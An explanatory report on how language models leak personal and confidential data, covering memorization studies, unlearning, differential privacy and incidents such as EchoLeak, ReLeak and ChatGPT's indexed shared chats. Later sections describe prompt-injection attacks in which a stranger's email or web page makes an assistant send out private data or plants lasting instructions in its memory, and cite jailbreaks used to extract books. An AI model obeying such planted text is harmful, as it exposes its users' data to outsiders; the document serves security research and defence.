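During training, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Most of what the model learns this way is general. For example, from thousands of sentences about storms, it learns which words tend to appear together. But no general pattern predicts the digits of a person's phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing that number.

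Repetition raises the risk that a model will memorize a passage, because each time the passage comes up in training, the software pushes the weights further in the same direction. Larger models also memorize more, because they have more room for details that fit no pattern. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) notes that a model is more likely to reproduce a passage if the user supplies more of the text before it.

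### One try and a thousand tries

The standard test for memorization gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The model chooses its most probable token at every step, so the result for each passage is yes or no.

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure how likely a model is to produce the passage over many tries. The formula is the same as for the unilateralist's curse. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

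1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each try succeeds with probability q = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 independent tries and 95% after about 3,000.

The two measures can rank passages in opposite orders. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives the right token a 90% chance at each step. It passes the standard test, but a random draw reproduces it 0.9^50 of the time, or about 0.5%. Suppose instead that the right token has a 99% chance at 49 steps but 40% at the remaining step, where a wrong token has the other 60%. This passage fails the standard test, yet a random draw reproduces it about 24% of the time.

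Chen and Shokri estimate in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that exact matching misses around 90% of training sequences, which models have memorized only in part. They recovered some sequences in which one or two of the last ten tokens were not the model's first choice.

An attacker who makes a thousand tries must still work out which answer is right. Al Sahili and colleagues generated 20 continuations for each passage and compared ways of picking the true one. Most methods designed to recognize training data did about as well as choosing the continuation that the model rated most probable.

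A developer can use a filter to lower q, the chance that a single try succeeds, or limit n, the number of tries, by restricting how often people can ask. If a filter cuts q to 0.0001, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries falls below 10%, but 10,000 tries raise it to 63%.

### What researchers have recovered

In 2021, researchers generated 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, and found that 604 of these contained passages copied word for word from the training data (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, 2021). About 13% of the memorized examples included names or contact details. GPT-2 could give the work address, email, phone and fax number of a man the researchers call Peter W., whose details appeared on only six web pages.

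Two years later, researchers found an attack that made ChatGPT output its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that 16.9% of the outputs tested contained memorized personal information. These rates come from deliberate attacks, so ordinary users would see such data far less often.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how much of a known set of personal details a model will reproduce. They studied Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, which they estimate contains 12.6 million email addresses. They checked 483 personal details by hand, gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each one, and counted exact matches.

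| Model size (weights) | Email addresses | IP addresses | US phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% |

Overall, the largest model reproduced 13.6% of the details and the smallest 2.7%. Size made much less difference for phone numbers. Partial matches can also reveal some information, and the models produced the right area code about five times as often as the full number.

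Commercial chatbots have safeguards that Pythia largely lacks. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover copyrighted books from four of these chatbots (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They didn't need to jailbreak Gemini or Grok. Jailbreaking took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, which then refused to continue past the first chapter.

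A famous book appears in training data far more often than a private person's address. Even so, when Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven copyrighted books, most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. They reported their method to the four companies on September 9, 2025. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. On December 9, after the usual 90 days' notice, the method still worked on some of the systems.

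Models can still disclose memorized personal data when a prompt is translated into another language, though some disclose much less. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly downloadable models with English passages that preceded 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers, and with French, German, Italian and Spanish translations of those passages. Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta trained on many languages, produced 548 of the handles from the English text and 501 from the Italian. GPT-J, trained mainly on English, produced 726 of the email addresses from the English text but only 121 from the French.

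Changing the wording of the passages reduced leaks more than changing their language. Paraphrasing the English passages cut the number of handles and email addresses the models produced to between a quarter and a third. Paraphrasing in another language cut it to about a tenth. This limits what a casual user is likely to get, but it also means a developer who tests a fix only in English can miss a leak in Italian.

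### Recall, inference and invention

A model can give a correct personal detail without having memorized it. It may have inferred the detail from other clues or guessed correctly.

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) let 303 EU residents enter their own names and see what GPT-4o produced for features such as eye color. GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 features. According to a companion paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), it was right about sex or gender for 94% of participants, sexual orientation for 83% and eye color for 74%.

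These figures don't necessarily show memorization, because many first names indicate gender, and a model that called everyone heterosexual would usually be right. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50% accuracy, compared with 28% for the others. When the researchers asked several models about people who did not exist, the models often gave a confident default answer, such as "+1" for a phone number.

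Guessing may not explain all the correct answers. Accuracy was 61% for facts that participants had made visible online and 32% for other facts, according to PPC Land's report on the study (2026). Accuracy also stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes. But people may be more willing to post the traits that are easiest to guess, so the gap does not prove recall.

A full date of birth is a better test. Staufer and colleagues estimate the chance of guessing one correctly at less than 1 in 35,000, so a model that gives a celebrity's correct date of birth has probably learned it. For the ordinary participants, date of birth was among the features GPT-4o got wrong most often.

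Researchers can tell recall from lucky guesses if they know what was in the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J produced 374 different email addresses from its training data without being asked about any particular person. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) compared emails a model had seen in training with similar ones it had not. The share of contact details the model recovered was at least ten times as large for the emails it had seen as for the others.

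Some published leak rates may be too high. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined earlier tests in 32 languages and found that they extracted personal data mainly because the questions contained clues. For example, if a company builds its email addresses from first and last names, a model given an employee's name can work out the address without having memorized it.

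*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) took steps to distinguish memorized addresses from guessed ones. It used real addresses from the bankrupt energy company Enron, discarded any that followed an obvious pattern, and added 100 invented employees for comparison. The models never produced an invented employee's address, but the largest produced 31 of the 200 real ones within ten tries. Models therefore do memorize personal data, though less often than some headline figures suggest.

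The right fix depends on whether the model recalled, inferred or invented the personal data. If it recalls a fact, the developer can remove the record and retrain. If it infers sexual orientation from a name and a few other clues, there may be no record to remove, and only a filter or a refusal can help. If it invents a phone number, it has disclosed nothing, but whoever owns that number may get calls.

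### Public facts in a new place

Almost all the personal data in these studies was already public. A US regulator released the Enron emails, and anyone could look up Peter W. on the six pages. A developer might argue that repeating such data does no further harm.

That objection is a good one for some of the tests, because someone who can supply the 80 tokens before an email address probably already has the page it appears on. The objection is weaker when a name is enough to get an answer, because the model then saves the person asking the work of finding the page.

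Wallace and colleagues add that people publish information for a purpose. Peter W. put his details on professional pages, but a customer service chatbot built on GPT-2 could have given them to anyone. In a worse case, GPT-2 invented a conversation about transgender rights between two real users. Their usernames appeared only twice on the web, both times in private chat logs leaked during a harassment campaign.

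Staufer and Morehouse point out that people make some personal data public by accident or only temporarily. Someone can delete a post they regret, but a model already trained on it may still reproduce it.

Collecting scattered facts about a person can do harm even if each fact is harmless. One page might name a woman's employer, another her running club and a third the street where she once sold a bicycle. A stranger who gets all three by asking an AI about her name could guess where to wait for her. The study of ordinary people's names does not show GPT-4o reliably combining facts this way, but it used only first and last names, and PPC Land reports that the researchers expect more personal data to appear when users supply more context.

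Participants saw no privacy violation in 87% of the outputs, partly because fewer than 3% of participants looked up their phone number or medical condition, the disclosures that worried people most. Even so, 72% wanted to be able to erase or correct what models produce about them.

### Filters, refusals, unlearning and retraining

A developer that learns of a memorized phone number has four main ways to stop its model from giving it out.

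| Fix | What it changes | How the data can still come out |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | What reaches the user | Someone gets around the filter or runs the model without it |
| Refusal training | How the model responds to certain questions | A jailbreak, or a limit on which answers the model can give |
| Unlearning | The weights, so that the data becomes hard to retrieve | Someone examines the model's probabilities, or compresses the model |
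| Retraining without the data | The whole model | The developer missed a copy in the training data |

An output filter checks each answer and blocks it if it contains, for example, a listed phone number. It is quick to install and requires no change to the model. Staufer and Morehouse warn that people can get around such filters and that the filters are hard to match to the risk each user faces. A filter that looks for one exact string will miss the same number written out in words. The developer also has to keep a list of the data it wants to protect, and that list can leak.

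Refusal training teaches a model to answer "I don't know" to certain questions. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested a method of this kind on a model they had taught invented personal details. The method seemed to have removed 82% of what the model had learned about certain people's years of birth. When the researchers restricted the model's answers to digits that could form a plausible year, the figure fell to 3%. The training had changed how the model answered but left the information almost intact.

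Even harmless training can undo some of this protection. Zhang and Mireshghallah trained three models to answer obscure factual questions that included no email addresses. Afterwards, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 74 of the 200 Enron addresses, up from 31. Its refusal rate stayed at about 9%, so a developer who checked only that rate would not have noticed the change. All the addresses came from one company, and results may differ for other kinds of personal data.

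Unlearning tries to remove the information itself. Many methods reverse the training step, making the right answer less probable. Hu and colleagues tested a model after one such treatment. It answered questions about postcodes with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting, but the right characters had only moved to the bottom of the model's ranking, and the researchers recovered about 97% of them by looking there. The test covered only five people's postcodes. A gentler method resisted recovery better, but it had removed less.

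These recoveries required access to the model's internal probabilities. A company that runs its own chatbot can hide most of these probabilities from users, so unlearning may work well enough in that case.

Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often store each weight with less precision to run a model more cheaply, and the rounding can cancel the small changes that unlearning made. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven methods on a Llama model and found that compression to 4 bits per weight brought back content the model had seemed to forget, while compression to 8 bits did not. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of their invented personal data. A newer method, described in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), kept word-for-word memorization low even at 4 bits, although some knowledge of the news articles it was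 meant to remove came back.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, argues that no removal method makes sense until the developer knows which facts about a person the model has memorized. The developer may also have to repeat unlearning in several languages. Earlier research cited by Nazare and colleagues found that a fact deleted in English typically survived in Spanish or Chinese.

Retraining without the data was the only fix that left Hu and colleagues nothing to recover. Retraining can cost millions of dollars, as Winograd noted, and takes far too long to be the first response to a leak. In practice, a developer would install a filter the same day and leave the data out of the next model, so the filter would have to keep blocking the data for months until that model is ready.

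### What removing one person's data does to others

Retraining protects the person whose data the developer removes, but it can expose someone else. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues showed this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) by training GPT-2 and other models on text that contained real email addresses from Enron, each appearing only once.

Researchers asked a trained model to continue 25,000 snippets of web text, noted which addresses it produced, removed those addresses from the data and trained it again. The removed addresses stopped appearing, but new ones took their place. The same 25,000 snippets stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal and retraining. Removing a tenth of the addresses at random also brought out new ones. Retraining without removing anything exposed fewer new addresses, so chance alone did not explain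 the effect.

The original model already assigned the newly exposed addresses nearly as high a probability as the addresses it produced, and a higher probability than those that never appeared. A person's data may therefore seem safe only because the model produces someone else's first.

Adding personal data to the training text can also make the data already there easier to extract. When Borkar and colleagues doubled the number of addresses in the training text, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. This was partly because there were more addresses to find, but they also extracted more of the existing ones. In one group of people whose own data had not changed, the number extracted rose more than sevenfold.

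A model sometimes starts to reproduce an address only after later training on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it made up as much as a third of all memorization in their experiments. The later text usually shares fragments with the address. For example, training on emails from several people called John can make a model more likely to reproduce the address of another John that it trained on much earlier. The researchers found 177 such cases. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, the model still reproduced only 10 of the addresses.

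The experiments used fairly small models and only email addresses, so the exact numbers may not hold for a commercial chatbot. But the experiments show that a single test after a fix is not enough. A developer that deletes one customer's records needs to check what the new model reveals about other customers, and check again after each later round of training.

### Limiting what a model learns

A developer can also try to keep personal data out of the model. The simplest way is to delete it from the training text, as Subramani and colleagues recommend, but this is hard to do accurately. They estimate that fewer than a quarter of the strings their software flagged as US phone numbers in the Pile really were phone numbers, so deleting them all would remove a lot of harmless text. Wallace and colleagues add that a filter would have to remove Peter W.'s details but keep a president's biography.

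Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model. In the basic definition, if two training sets are identical except for one record, no outcome of training may be more than e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The training software can meet a version of this definition that allows a small margin of error by capping how far each record can move the weights and then adding random noise.

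Differential privacy gives weaker protection when the same information appears in several records. If ε is 1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Five records together can change it by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. A guarantee that covers single web pages would therefore protect Peter W. much less, because his details were on six of them. To protect him as a person, the developer would have to find all six pages and treat them as one record.

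Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights released in September 2025. The company ran the standard 50-token test on about a million random passages from the training data and found no memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested it on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, and 9.8% when it had five tries at each.

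The two results are compatible, because most random passages appear only once and the guarantee covers only single records. VaultGemma still reproduced fewer of the passages than two similar models, Llama 3.2 1B (10.7%) and Gemma 2 2B (10.9%). These models also differ from VaultGemma in size or training, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap.

Diwan and colleagues asked VaultGemma 200 times for the contact details of people with common first names, and two answers matched real people. They could not see the training data and do not present the matches as proof of memorization.

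### Copies that nobody can update

Pythia, GPT-J, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3.1 are open-weight models. Researchers can study them closely because the developers have published the weights. As with the model that Scatter Lab put on GitHub, a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

Most of the fixes also work less well on a downloaded model. Its owner can run it without the filter, read the probabilities that a hosted chatbot hides, and make as many attempts as their computer allows. They can also train it further. Zhang and Mireshghallah point out that an attacker with no private data could extract memorized addresses by training a model on harmless facts.

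Personal details memorized by a published model are exposed from the day of release, perhaps permanently, whether or not the law treats the model file as containing personal data. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in 2019, and every copy can still output the work address that Peter W. had then.

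## Confidential data shown to the wrong people

An assistant that reads a company's email usually runs on its developer's servers, where one change protects every customer at once. Fast fixes therefore work better for confidential data than for memorized data, which may be in a model that strangers have downloaded and the developer can no longer update. The developer can usually fix a leak of confidential data, but someone may exploit it first.

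### One user's data on another's screen

Sometimes the software mixes up its users. In the ChatGPT error of March 2023, data left over from one person's request could go to the next person. The bug was in an open-source library maintained outside OpenAI, and OpenAI sent the maintainers a patch. Besides chat titles, the bug may have shown some users the first message of a stranger's new conversation. Subscribers who opened their account page between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. on March 20 might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address and card expiry date.

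This happened without an attack. The first person to find an error of this kind may well be someone who has just received another user's data, so researchers have little chance to find it first. A nine-hour window is short, but the software was disclosing data on its own the whole time.

OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data actually reached someone else was "extremely low". It compared several sets of records to work out whom to notify. It also improved its logging so it could tell when the problem was happening and confirm that it had stopped. This change suggests the earlier logs were not quite good enough for either purpose. A few confirmation emails may have gone to the wrong people before March 20, though OpenAI confirmed no cases.

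A mix-up can also be hard to recognize, because a language model can invent a convincing medical record. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, reports that ChatGPT exposed other users' health and personal information. OpenAI takes such reports through the website Bugcrowd, where this one received the top priority rating, a $2,000 reward and a note that the flaw had been fixed. Uzonyi says this happened only after the case was reopened. A reviewer who mistakes a real leak for an invention will close the report and leave the flaw unfixed. The developer can check its own records for the person, but the researcher who sees the output cannot. The details of the case come from Uzonyi alone, although the reward indicates that OpenAI eventually took it seriously.

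### Files that too many people can open

An AI assistant can disclose confidential material even when its software works as designed. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot to help with her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February.

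Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells tools for monitoring agents, and Bargury gave no figures. Microsoft, which has less reason to exaggerate the problem, calls it one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot.

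Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but in many companies that is far more than anyone intended. This problem, known as oversharing, arises when someone shares a site with the whole staff, creates a public link and forgets it, or adds people to a group whose access nobody has reviewed in years. Most employees never found such files because searching took too long. Bargury points out that companies relied on this effort to deter the curious, and that "agents don't get frustrated or tired".

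In the formula for copying, the exposure window may have been open for years, and the assistant raises the rate. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 employees can open a layoff plan, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of coming across it on any given day. The chance that at least one of them finds it within 30 days is about 6%. If an assistant makes each discovery a hundred times as likely, the chance rises above 99%. A permission that did little harm for years can therefore become dangerous when the company switches on an assistant.

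Each company has to correct its own permissions, because there is no software flaw for Microsoft to patch. Microsoft publishes a guide to doing so. The leak is easy to prevent in principle, since a company can correct permissions before it introduces the assistant, but somebody has to review every site, link and group. An employee may need only one innocent question to find something the review missed.

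As a second barrier, a company can label an email confidential and set a rule that Copilot must not process it. In early 2026, a bug let Copilot process such emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the rule. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* reports that customers complained on January 21 and that Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory dated February 3. Microsoft began to release a fix in early February, according to *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails*. The bug may have begun before customers reported it, although Intelligibberish gives January 21 as the day it first appeared.

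By Microsoft's account, Copilot broke a rule in this case but disclosed nothing to the wrong person. A company that checks only whether its software respects permissions would notice that problem but miss the one in Brenda's case, where Copilot disclosed the plan without breaking any rule.

### Instructions from a stranger

The most worrying leaks involve an outsider who wants the data. When an assistant answers a question, the model receives the user's request and whatever emails, files or web pages the assistant has found, all as text. If one of those emails contains instructions, the model may follow them as though they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

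An assistant can leak data this way only if it reads text from an outsider, has access to private data, and can send data out. A workplace assistant often meets all three conditions because its users want it to do work that requires them. It has to read a customer's email to summarize it, and open the company's files to prepare for a meeting. Filtering out suspicious messages is hard because ordinary work emails often contain instructions too.

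In January 2025, the company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw of this kind in Copilot, which Aim named EchoLeak. An attacker only had to email an employee, who could later set off the leak by asking Copilot an ordinary question. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not need to click on anything. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the flaw put at risk the user's chat history and any emails or files that Copilot had fetched. Ravia, who led the research, knew of no setting that would have let customers prevent the leak, so they had to wait for Microsoft to fix it, unlike oversharing, which only the customer can fix.

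TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft took nearly five months to fix the vulnerability. It had a fix ready by April but held it back when its engineers found further flaws in May.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (September 2025) reported that OpenAI had patched ShadowLeak, a flaw that the security firm Radware had found in ChatGPT's deep research tool. The flaw could have exposed Gmail data from users who had linked their accounts to the tool.

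Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, which needed a single click from the victim. The data at risk included emails, meeting details, one-time security codes, and files such as salary records and acquisition plans. The codes expire within minutes, but a thief may still have time to use one to get into another account. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it in early June 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no active attacks as of June 17.

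On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click flaws in Copilot, found by the same team that had found EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks. Each flaw used a different Copilot feature to get data out: displaying images, creating files, or running code (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). When the team tested the file-creation flaw, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*). Someone watching the screen would therefore have seen no sign of the leak.

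The ChatGPT flaw of October 2026 was more conventional. According to InternetUA, a public chat page could run an attacker's code in the account of any logged-in user who opened it. The code could copy the user's private chats and act in the user's name. Programmers could fix this flaw by correcting the faulty part of the website, because the attack did not depend on misleading a language model. Prompt injection is harder to fix because it exploits the way a model reads text.

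### How long the repairs took

| Case | Data at risk | Reported | Fixed | Known misuse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT session error | Chat titles, contact details, partial card details | Came to light March 20, 2023 | Service offline March 20, patch within days | Some users saw other people's data; no attack | OpenAI |
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Chats, emails, files | January 2025 | Nearly five months later | None, according to Microsoft | Ravia; TechSpot |
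| Copilot email error | Sent and draft emails labeled confidential | January 21, 2026 | From early February 2026 | None, according to Microsoft | *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*; Intelligibberish |
| SearchLeak (Copilot) | Emails, security codes, meetings, files | Date not published | Early June 2026 | No reports by June 17 | TechRadar; ThaiCERT |
| ChatGPT web flaw | Private chats, control of the account | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | Unknown; researchers tested only their own accounts | InternetUA |
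| ReLeak: running code | Confidential data the user could open | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | None known to Cato | Faisal |
| ReLeak: created files | Same | Same | November 11, 2026 | None known to Cato | Faisal |
| ReLeak: images | Same | Same | November 15, 2026 | None known to Cato | Faisal |

OpenAI confirmed the October flaw after three days, raised its severity rating to critical, and closed it five days later. Microsoft was slower with ReLeak. Cato sent its reports between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took 28 to 50 days to fix the flaw for running code, 83 to 105 for created files, and 87 to 109 for images.

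The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because a hurried, narrow patch for prompt injection may leave similar flaws open. The further flaws that delayed the EchoLeak fix show that this danger is real. Still, nearly five months is a long time to leave company mailboxes at risk. Aim co-founder Adir Gruss put it on the "very high side", according to TechSpot. Microsoft took about as long to fix Reprompt, a one-click flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, which The Next Web says was reported in August 2025 and patched in January 2026.

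These are all response times. The exposure windows were longer, and none of the researchers' dates shows when they opened.

### Who got there first

As far as anyone knows, researchers found EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the ReLeak flaws before any thief did, and they disclosed them only after Microsoft had fixed them. Cato published its findings 18 days after the last fix, so its report did not alert attackers to an open flaw. If nobody else had found the flaws, no confidential data leaked and there was nothing to recall. These cases are the best evidence for fast fixes, and that evidence doesn't depend on the data at risk being harmless.

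However, this evidence is biased. Researchers publish the flaws they find, partly because their employers sell security products and benefit from the publicity, while thieves have every reason to keep their findings secret. A list compiled from researchers' announcements will therefore show researchers finding flaws first, regardless of who finds the unlisted ones first.

It is also hard to know whether anyone misused a flaw. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* explains that tools on the user's side could not detect what that attack took. ShadowLeak was even harder to detect because it ran on OpenAI's own servers. The only trace was a harmless-looking request to summarize the day's emails, according to Briefly's *OpenAI plugs ShadowLeak bug in ChatGPT*. In such cases the victim's employer has to rely on the developer's logs to investigate.

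How reassuring it is to find no misuse depends on how likely the investigation was to find it. Let p be the chance that someone used the flaw before the fix, and d the chance that an investigation would detect this. The investigation finds nothing if there was no misuse, which has probability 1 − p, or if there was misuse but it went undetected, which has probability p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd. After an investigation that finds nothing, the chance that there was misuse is therefore

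p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p, the chance of misuse before the investigation, is 20%. If the investigation would have detected 90% of misuse, finding none reduces that chance to about 2%. If it would have detected only 10%, the chance falls only to about 18%.

Microsoft's confirmation that EchoLeak had affected no customers carries more weight than Cato's statement that it knew of no victims of ReLeak, because Microsoft runs the servers and Cato cannot see most customers' data. But Ravia does not explain how Microsoft checked, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in reporting that no customers were affected. In March 2023 OpenAI had records good enough to identify the people affected and write to them. A company whose logs contain no evidence of a leak would not know whom to notify, even if someone did take the data.

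Researchers may not always find flaws before thieves do. Antipov reports that AI agents helped Cato find the ReLeak flaws. Under the team's direction, the agents wrote tests, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. This should help researchers find flaws sooner, but thieves can use AI agents too, so a repair that takes three months becomes riskier as flaws become easier to find.

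### New features, the same weakness

Each patch seems to have stopped the attack it was meant to stop, but similar attacks kept working. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers disclosed at least seven ways of stealing data through Microsoft's Copilot products: EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, the three ReLeak flaws, and CoSnitch. Varonis researchers tried the technique behind Reprompt on the business version of Copilot and were surprised that it still worked despite the extra safeguards.

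It is more troubling that ReLeak's image flaw, as Antipov notes, sent data out by a route similar to SearchLeak's. Microsoft had patched SearchLeak in early June, and by August 20 Cato had reported the new version, which, unlike SearchLeak, didn't need a click. Microsoft's prompt injection filters failed to block any of the three ReLeak attacks. The team, quoted by Faisal, concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

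Repeated flaws weaken the case for relying on fast fixes, even if researchers usually find each flaw before thieves do. Suppose thieves had an independent 5% chance of learning about each of the seven flaws before Microsoft fixed it. The chance that they learned about at least one in time is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. A developer can lower this figure by fixing flaws faster or by having fewer of them. But Copilot has been gaining features, and Faisal points out that displaying images, writing files and running code each became a new way for data to leak.

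CoSnitch raises a different problem because its effects could last. Copilot can remember things about a user between conversations, and a web page could plant instructions in that memory. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the planted instructions survived password changes and sign-outs, and the only reliable way to remove them was for the user to review and reset Copilot's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported in August 2026 that Microsoft had patched the flaw on its servers. A patch that only blocks new instructions would leave the old ones in place, so a developer also has to clean up the saved memory of users who were attacked earlier.

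The alternative is to design the assistant so that a hidden instruction can do little damage. For example, if the assistant can't send anything out, a stranger's email can't make it send them data. Ravia argues that an email from outside a company should never be able to direct an assistant to the company's private data. This restriction would prevent whole classes of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

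Preventive designs can have flaws, though. Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that Copilot's tool for running code had no network traffic in or out, but Cato's team still got data out of it. A cautious company can keep its most sensitive files where the assistant cannot open them, but then its employees must work on those files without the assistant's help.

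## How soon leaked material is copied and how long copies last

No one is known to have stolen data through the Copilot flaws before Microsoft fixed them. In the summer of 2025, however, strangers could read thousands of ChatGPT users' conversations through Google. OpenAI acted about a day after the first press report, but other people still ended up with copies of around 100,000 chats.

### Two days at OpenAI

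ChatGPT's Share button saves a snapshot of a conversation at its own web address, so that the user can send someone the link. In 2025 OpenAI added a checkbox labeled "Make this chat discoverable". Constantinescu (2025), in *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy*, explains that search engines such as Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo could list a chat once the user had created a link and ticked the box.

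Shared ChatGPT chats could be exposed once OpenAI introduced the checkbox that let search engines index them, but the exact date is not public. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* places it earlier in 2025, and CPO Magazine also found the start unclear. On Wednesday, July 30, Fast Company reported that private-looking chats were appearing on Google, nearly 4,500 of them according to The Washington Times (2025). On Thursday, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that OpenAI had removed the option. According to the full statement in Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*, the change was to reach all users by Friday morning, and OpenAI was also working to remove the chats from search results.

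Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that nearly 50,000 shared ChatGPT chats vanished from Google's index the day after the newsletter's first article about them. But 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher had scraped nearly 100,000 of the indexed chats. Digital Digging and a Belgian researcher, Nicolas Deleur, also found 110,000 chats in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. Anyone who knew a chat's original address could still read the complete conversation there.

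Fast Company, in the first press report, counted less than a twentieth of what the researcher collected, so anyone relying on that report would have badly underestimated the leak.

It is hard to say how much an even faster response would have helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checkbox had been available for 100 days before the press report and that outsiders made one batch of copies a day. If copying continued at that rate, the extra day OpenAI took to respond added only about 1% to the total, and OpenAI could have prevented much more by noticing the problem earlier than by reacting faster. But readers of the report learned where to look. If that raised the rate to 50 batches on the last day, a third of all the copying happened after the story broke, and journalists could have helped by warning the company before they published.

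OpenAI could probably have had some of the copies removed. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging that the archive would probably honor a request from OpenAI to exclude the shared chats, but that OpenAI had not made one. Digital Digging says it notified OpenAI and got no reply. Even a successful request would not have deleted the researcher's collection or anything people had already saved from the archive.

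Saving the shared chats took little skill. Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch* describes how a researcher who goes by dead1nfluence used the Wayback Machine's public interface to get a list of them, then downloaded them with basic command-line tools. The list included chats from ChatGPT, Grok, Copilot, Claude, Mistral and Qwen. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* puts the total at more than 130,000.

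Software did most of this copying. Search engines and scrapers collect pages automatically, including chats that few people would find interesting. Even for material that nobody is looking for, the copying rate can be high and a fast fix can come too late.

A copy that nobody reads does little harm, however. Suppose 100,000 chats are copied and one in 1,000 eventually reaches somebody who knows the writer and uses it against them. Each writer's risk is 0.1%, but about 100 people are harmed. The real proportion is unknown because the counts include every available chat, whether or not anyone opened it.

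### What people thought they were sharing

Every user whose chat appeared on Google had pressed Share, and OpenAI stressed in its statement that they had also ticked a box. A user who wanted everyone to read a chat lost nothing when strangers found it. Many of the chats were harmless in this way, including plenty of requests for help with LinkedIn posts.

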